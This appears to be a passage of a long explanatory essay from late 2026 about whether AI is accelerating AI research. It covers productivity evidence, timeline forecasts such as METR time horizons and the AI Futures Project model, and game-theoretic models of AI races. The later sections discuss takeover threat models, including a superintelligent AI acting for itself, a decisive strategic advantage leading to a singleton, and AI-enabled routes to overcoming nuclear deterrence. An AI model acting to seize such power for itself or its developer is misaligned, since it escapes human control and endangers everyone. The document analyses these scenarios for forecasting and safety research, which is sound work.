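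METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence, and it had already criticised Anthropic's more formal surveys. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

Tadepalli tests such numbers by working out what else they would imply. He calculates that even a sevenfold uplift would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, to losing its frontier models. He doubts that the researchers would agree. People who have just finished a week's work in a day remember it when a poll asks for a productivity multiple, even though most weeks aren't like that. Tadepalli also suspects that people who answer "12 times" would never describe themselves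 as 1,100 percent more productive.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use frontier AI in place of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. Tadepalli converts both answers into an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. He expects the true uplift to be a little higher. The survey compares new AI with older AI, and GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the uplift over working without AI must be larger than 1.3. This comparison is more relevant to the recent acceleration, since researchers were already using AI before October 2025. But the survey comes from a different company, and choices between hypothetical budgets are also a kind of self-report.

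Records of what researchers produce suggest an intermediate speedup. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated the resulting uplift to research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. This result depends little on how well coding and other work substitute for each other, and more on whether AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Assuming that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, and that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers might also be producing code of little value because AI makes it easy. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he notes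 that others at METR disagree.

The best reason to distrust self-reports comes from an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19 percent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown no longer applies, because the AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured still matters. Kwa attributes part of that gap to inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic.

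METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The results, published in February (METR 2026), suggested that AI sped developers up, but did not rule out zero effect for either the returning developers or the new recruits. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

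METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because AI had become too popular for the study design to work. Some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred people. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long a single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

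No comparable experiment exists for researchers inside an AI company in late 2026. Estimates of labour uplift range from 1.3 to 12 and use different baselines. An uplift of 2 to 5 fits most of the evidence. It agrees with Kwa's figures for code, allows for some help with other work, and would be enough to explain METR's doubling if experiment compute had also grown faster than usual.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

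On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, its record of pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the loss as a common measure for companies to use when agreeing on safety standards (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

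The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should slow, because each further reduction in loss needs a larger increase in compute than the last.

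AI may have contributed to this, but OpenAI also had old problems to fix. The pseudonymous *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Human researchers could have produced most of those ideas before AI was much help, and OpenAI could then have applied them together using a large stock of unused compute. In that case, the steep decline would end once OpenAI had caught up. The break is too recent to show whether the decline will end.

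A sevenfold change in the loss trend also does not mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he notes that pretraining is only the first stage of training and that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

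The discrepancy has now reversed, with OpenAI's loss breaking from its trend while the Epoch index and a similar METR index have not. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which could hide an improvement in the underlying model. The Swedish site Techkoll reported this in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), adding that METR presented it as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved abruptly in 2026, but weak evidence about the effect of AI on OpenAI's research.

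### Research judgement and other gaps

Most of these measures concern tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer or an expert can grade. But much of research is deciding what to try next, and choosing well is especially valuable when compute for experiments is scarce. A fair test of that judgement would have AI and human experts design experiments and draw conclusions, with the same coding agent running everyone's experiments so that programming skill made no difference.

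If AI then turned out to use experiment compute twice as efficiently as the experts, that would weaken the objection that AI researchers would run out of compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling that efficiency would speed up software progress by about 37 percent. But choosing among experiments within a short test is easier than choosing a research programme whose value may take a year to become clear. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

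Better tests may be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's models already solve a growing share of the tasks in the benchmarks behind the company's index.

The evidence also comes from very few companies. METR has assessed the acceleration in this depth at only one, and the loss records come from two. Tadepalli mentions Google DeepMind as a reason not to generalise. Many observers had assumed that it was falling behind because its internal models were weaker, but in late 2026 its new Gemini models caught up with the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. That recovery would be hard to explain if AI's help with research were already the main difference between the leading developers. Google DeepMind might still be behind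 on its internal models, which outsiders cannot compare.

None of these studies tested whether faster AI research leads to superhuman ability in other fields. The AI Futures Project used METR's findings when it moved its dates earlier. In its model, superhuman AI researchers develop AI that beats experts at nearly everything by doing more AI research. People who expect a long delay usually dispute that step because data from other fields is scarce. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds, since Anthropic could double its pace again without producing any of the missing data.

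## Forecasts made by extrapolating trends

Many forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive, including the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, are extrapolations. A forecaster chooses something measurable that has been growing steadily, fits a curve to it, and decides what value would count as superhuman. The forecast date is when the curve reaches that value.

Choosing the threshold a trend must reach can matter more than measuring the trend. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure, is the length of task that an AI completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. A working month is about 167 hours, so AI would reach a one-month horizon after 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. But nobody knows whether a one-month horizon is enough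 to fully automate programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that this might require a horizon of one month or of 100 years.

| Horizon that counts as superhuman | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
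| 100 working years | 13.6 | 54 months | 95 months |

These figures all assume steady doubling. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach, so some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. If the first took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the 100-year horizon would be about 30 months away instead of 54, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

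Some forecasters extrapolate AI companies' revenue instead of AI's abilities. At the end of 2025, the leading companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this calculation a little weight, though it acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

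### Comparisons with the brain

The oldest method is to estimate when computers will match the processing power of the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that it would arrive in 2029, and he has never changed that date. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good. But Moravec's first prediction was wrong, and people are more likely to remember old predictions that now look plausible.

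Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI comparable to the brain. Training GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about 10^23 calculations. Cotra combined several guesses about how many more calculations a transformative AI would need. Some were based on the human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. The highest was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected how much companies would spend, how fast chips would get cheaper and how much algorithms would improve. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it forward to 2040.

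Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He concluded that the method had worked but one input had made the predicted date wrong. Cotra had expected effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. Alexander says AI needed about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute. That increase would take 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

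Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, at about 30 percent a year. The actual rate was about 200 percent. Researchers had already found the easy improvements for that image task, while language models still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

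Some critics came close to finding the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depended on computers continuing to get cheaper, and briefly noted that the estimate for algorithms came from a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, said the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers where it should have used ranges. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, rejected the whole method, partly because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant, though no such approach has been necessary so far.

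Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model gives 2030 as the date for AGI when it uses Epoch's figures. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because the date fits other current forecasts, but that agreement cannot confirm the method. Growth rates for 2020 to 2025 are now known, but the amount of computing AGI requires is still a guess.

### The length of tasks AI can do

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI test results in terms of how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which that chance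 is 50 percent.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

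Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. The larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January gave the same long-run figure but showed clearly faster growth since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that release, estimated the faster growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because AI companies had been rapidly raising the share of their computing used for reinforcement learning, and they cannot keep doing so once that share is large.

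The slowdown had not arrived by late 2026. In January Cotra had guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. Five weeks later METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November METR published new measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, using much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week, and the doubling time was 3.6 months. At that rate, if a working week is 40 hours, the horizon would reach a working month after about two doublings, or seven and a half months.

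The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The choice of tasks affects the horizon more. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the horizon is about 20 times longer for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than for METR's tasks. These differences shift a forecast less than their size suggests. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by about five months, and a factor of 20 shifts it by about 17.

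Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. This means that going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier than it looked, but the fast growth since GPT-5 is harder to dismiss this way, because the best models had already passed the easy range by then.

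A larger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over jobs, most of which involve other people and goals that a computer cannot score. Its November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR staff found none of the tests that AI designed for them useful, and AI graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

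In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure how much this matters, using data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work with AI. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. His central estimate for OpenAI is about 12 minutes. Redwood Research had estimated a much smaller gap, a factor of two or three, between METR's tasks and random tasks inside AI companies.

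Part of Naam's gap may come from the 80 percent standard. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff set are impossible, no AI can meet that standard at any task length. Naam also compares real work with estimates that he reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, since METR had not measured all of these models. But he found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, the forecast milestones could arrive decades later, whereas a constant 33-fold gap would delay them by less than two years.

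### Whether progress has sped up

Forecasters also disagree about whether to extend a straight line or one that bends upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. To imitate real forecasting, Epoch fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted the following six months.

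Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. This suggests that AI moved to a faster pace around 2024 but does not show that the pace keeps increasing. Several upward-bending curves fitted the individual measures about as well, including some that imply much earlier dates, so the data are not enough to identify the right one.

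WeirdML may be the exception because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for those conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

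*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, argues that a higher score shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so a trend that is straight on one scale may curve on another. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because they are measured in hours, but Fithian's result shows that equal multiples of hours are not equal steps in difficulty.

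### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model adds the effect of AI on AI research to these trends. As published in December 2025, it has three stages:

- **Automating programming.** The model extends METR's trend until AI could replace a company's entire programming staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The trend bends down if growth in chips and staff slows, and up if AI speeds up research.
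- **Automating research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher at it, the Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived.
- **The intelligence explosion.** AI does all the research, and the model estimates when it will become Top-Expert-Dominating AI and then superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as AI twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

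The third stage does not always produce an explosion. Under the project's median assumptions, and without extra computing or better programming, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 percent longer than the last, but the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of simulations. The project calls its conversion from research skill to general ability "very rough", so its dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are less reliable than its dates for automated research.

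The forecasts have changed repeatedly since *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues titled it after the year they thought most likely, but clarified in a note that November that their medians had been somewhat later. Eli Lifland, who works on the forecasts with Kokotajlo, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
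|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in task length |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo, even odds before 2029 | New measures, with little change in dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All forecasters, 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

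In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model gave later dates, mainly because the group had found mistakes in the previous version. With median assumptions and doubling times that shorten, the old version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. About two of the five added years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before that milestone. The old version had left out the way ideas get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much intermediate AI systems would help. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, the need for computing to run experiments added about another, and revised estimates of other quantities accounted for the rest. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the model's output from the forecasters' personal views, which changed less.

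In Kokotajlo's own version of the model, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. When he assumed that each doubling takes the same time, instead of less time than the last, and kept everything else the same, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With steady doubling every four months, it arrived in 2030.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR had revised its measurements and new models had done well, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement required that change, which by itself moves his forecast about six months earlier at his new doubling time.

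By August the group was unhappy with relying on an unknown threshold, and had added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The group also began to assume in its forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, so its newer forecasts are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

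Using METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by then at less than 4 percent. The group used several methods to estimate a date from the new figure. Extending the staff's own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. The group also ran the full model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

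The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic. The filtered model also relies on the few simulations that produced a result to which the model gave a very low probability, and such an unlikely result might instead mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

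### Learning or instability

The group also compares the predictions in *AI 2027* with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, which they later revised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

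A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17 percent as much as predicted. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80 percent of the prediction, had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores that AI is useful, but the reply does not address the shortfall in research speed. By November the group believed that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI had improved in the meantime, but such a large swing also suggests that the earlier estimate, the later one or both were badly wrong.

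Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, and outsiders could examine the reasons for the December and April revisions. The group also moved its dates in both directions, which is reassuring, because a forecaster who always moves the same way should have anticipated the next revision. November's revision is harder to judge, since Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. The forecast also moved by several years in eleven months, which is a reason not to be confident in any particular year. In December 2025 Lifland gave about a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, and less than a year later he expected a more advanced milestone by the end of that year.

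The claim that superhuman AI could exist before 2050 depends much less on these choices. Even the slowest case in the table at the start of this section, a horizon of 100 working years with a doubling every seven months, takes less than eight years. The date would fall after 2050 only if growth slowed sharply or if progress on tasks that a computer can check carried over poorly to the rest of human work. Both are plausible. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, which for METR's trend is about seven years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still gave a 6 percent chance that AGI would not exist in 2050, and Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after 2085.

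## Models of a race in which a small lead decides the outcome

The argument that building superhuman AI first would give a developer power over everyone else usually goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether the first developer gets one depends on how far ahead it is compared with the length of the "takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts days or weeks and the leader is a few months ahead, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If it lasts decades, rivals can copy, buy or steal what they lack, so nobody gets far ahead. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months could produce either outcome.

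The advantage leads to a single world power, which Bostrom calls a singleton, only if its holder uses it. People with a large advantage may hold back because conquest is costly, because they doubt it will work, or because their own officials resist. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI acting for itself would have fewer reasons to hold back. This part of the argument is weaker if people still control the AI, since they would still have their usual reasons for caution. A singleton could take many forms, from a dictatorship to a democratic world government.

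A lead can grow very large without any sudden jump in technology, if progress speeds up for the leader first. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrases a common objection and then disputes it. The objection is that sudden jumps are rare and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Those who raise it also expect trade and theft to spread the technology and coalitions to form against the leader. The point about coalitions is only moderately strong, because the second to tenth most powerful countries could together overpower the strongest one but seldom try.

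### Six months and 500,000 years

In his talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016) imagined an AI no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he supposed that this AI would think a million times faster than its makers. In one week it would do a million weeks of human work, or about 19,000 years, which Harris rounded to 20,000. A developer six months ahead of its competitors would therefore be 500,000 years ahead.

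The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that thinking is the only part of research that takes time. Suppose 1 percent of a project's time is spent waiting for things that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as chemical reactions or the construction of a laboratory. That waiting time remains, so the project speeds up at most 100-fold. If thinking becomes a million times faster and w is the share of time spent waiting, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/1,000,000).

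| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of research | Human research time matched in six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 times | 500,000 years |
| 0.1 percent | About 1,000 times | About 500 years |
| 1 percent | About 100 times | About 50 years |
| 10 percent | About 10 times | About 5 years |
| 50 percent | About 2 times | About 1 year |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from almost the same number as Harris but arrive at a far smaller speedup. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, which amounts to a million human researchers. Even if these copies made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

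### What a tenfold speed-up does to a six-month lead

Suppose company B is six months behind company A, and each company's AI doubles in capability every year. A's AI is then about 1.4 times as capable as B's. That ratio stays constant as long as both keep growing exponentially at this rate.

Now suppose A's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster, and B's reaches the same level six months later. In those six months A makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. When B speeds up, A is five years ahead by that measure, and its AI is 32 times as capable as B's. From then on both improve at the new pace, so the ratio stays at 32, even though B is only six months behind in calendar time.

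A's final lead depends on how long it alone has the faster research. If that period is d months, the lead is 6 + 9d months of research at the old pace.

| B speeds up after | A's lead at the old pace | Ratio of capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 months | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 33 months | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 60 months | 32 |
| 12 months | 114 months | 724 |

The example assumes that B steals nothing. If B stole A's latest model, the lead would disappear at once. If, after a month, B stole only the method of speeding up research, A would end up 15 months ahead instead of 60. Legal copying could have a similar effect, because researchers change jobs and companies can study a rival's products. The example also assumes that the two companies share no suppliers. In practice, a chipmaker that used A's discoveries to improve its chips might also sell them to B.

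The example also leaves out the limits that compute and physical production impose. Suppose A's fast progress stops after five years' worth of improvement because its software is as good as its chips allow. B reaches the same limit six months later, and the whole lead is gone within a year of A's speed-up. A company can also be five years ahead in designing drones without having built any. A temporary lead can still be decisive, but only if its holder can turn it into power before it disappears.

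### From better AI to power over rivals

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for a small lead to decide the outcome. Military capability must improve so quickly that other states can neither keep up nor intervene, and the AI must undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could build similar systems or attack the project before it finished.

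Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most conflicts without removing their nuclear deterrent. A state could gain it with AI-enabled cyberweapons that destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would let a state overcome the nuclear deterrent too, perhaps by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by shooting down the missiles.

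These routes would take different amounts of time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes judging each route by the materials it needs, how long someone would need to control the AI, and what could counter it. Cyberweapons need only computers, so a developer could use them during a lead of a few months. Missile defence needs interceptors, and tracking submarines across an ocean probably needs new sensors. The quickest routes therefore seem to offer the lesser kind of dominance. AI that found mobile launchers in existing satellite images would be an exception, but a state with submarines could still retaliate.

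### Safety in a race

A race could also be dangerous before anyone wins it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

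A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when μ is small, cutting corners does. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose. The answer depends on what the teams know:

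- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is ε times the 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway. These balance when s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** A team then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. The chance of disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).
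- **Every team knows every capability.** If the best team leads the second by Δ, the second must be less safe than the leader by Δ to overtake it. This stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety is Δ/e. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so other formulas for the chance of disaster apply when μ is large. The table gives the results for μ = 2.

| | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities |
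|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity and a larger μ always make the race safer, while additional teams usually make it more dangerous. Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams that discover they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners. The race is always safest when no team knows any capability, including its own, but full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if everyone knows every capability and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

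Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how believing that a small lead is decisive could make the winner reckless. It cannot show that this belief is true, because it assumes that the first AI would be very powerful. It also treats the race as a single choice, so a team cannot slow down after seeing a rival do so.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that chance. Two firms develop AI until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk becomes high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will. If firms see immediately when a rival stops, neither goes past the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. Information makes this race safer. This reverses Armstrong's result because the information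 is about whether a rival has stopped, not how capable it is.

But even this kind of information can do harm. If firms are moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. If they have little confidence in their rival's rationality, they always race to disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Disaster becomes possible when the leading AI gets ahead of safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate G. If both slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow at only gG, where g is the speed of that research as a fraction of full speed. With a constant risk, slowing down is more profitable for both only if the annual risk from racing exceeds (1 − g)G. For example, if racing would raise profits by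 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half speed, firms that care only about profit would accept a risk of up to about 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less likely to slow down if they can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats gains a larger lead before its rival can respond.

An experiment with people gives modest evidence that competition causes recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour helped to explain the unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone could not explain. But participants playing for small payments may behave very differently from governments or companies.

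### Keeping a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival depends on staying ahead of China. People who hold this view often add that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety. The Armstrong model partly supports this claim. When every team knows every team's capability, doubling the leader's margin doubles its safety level, until it reaches total safety.

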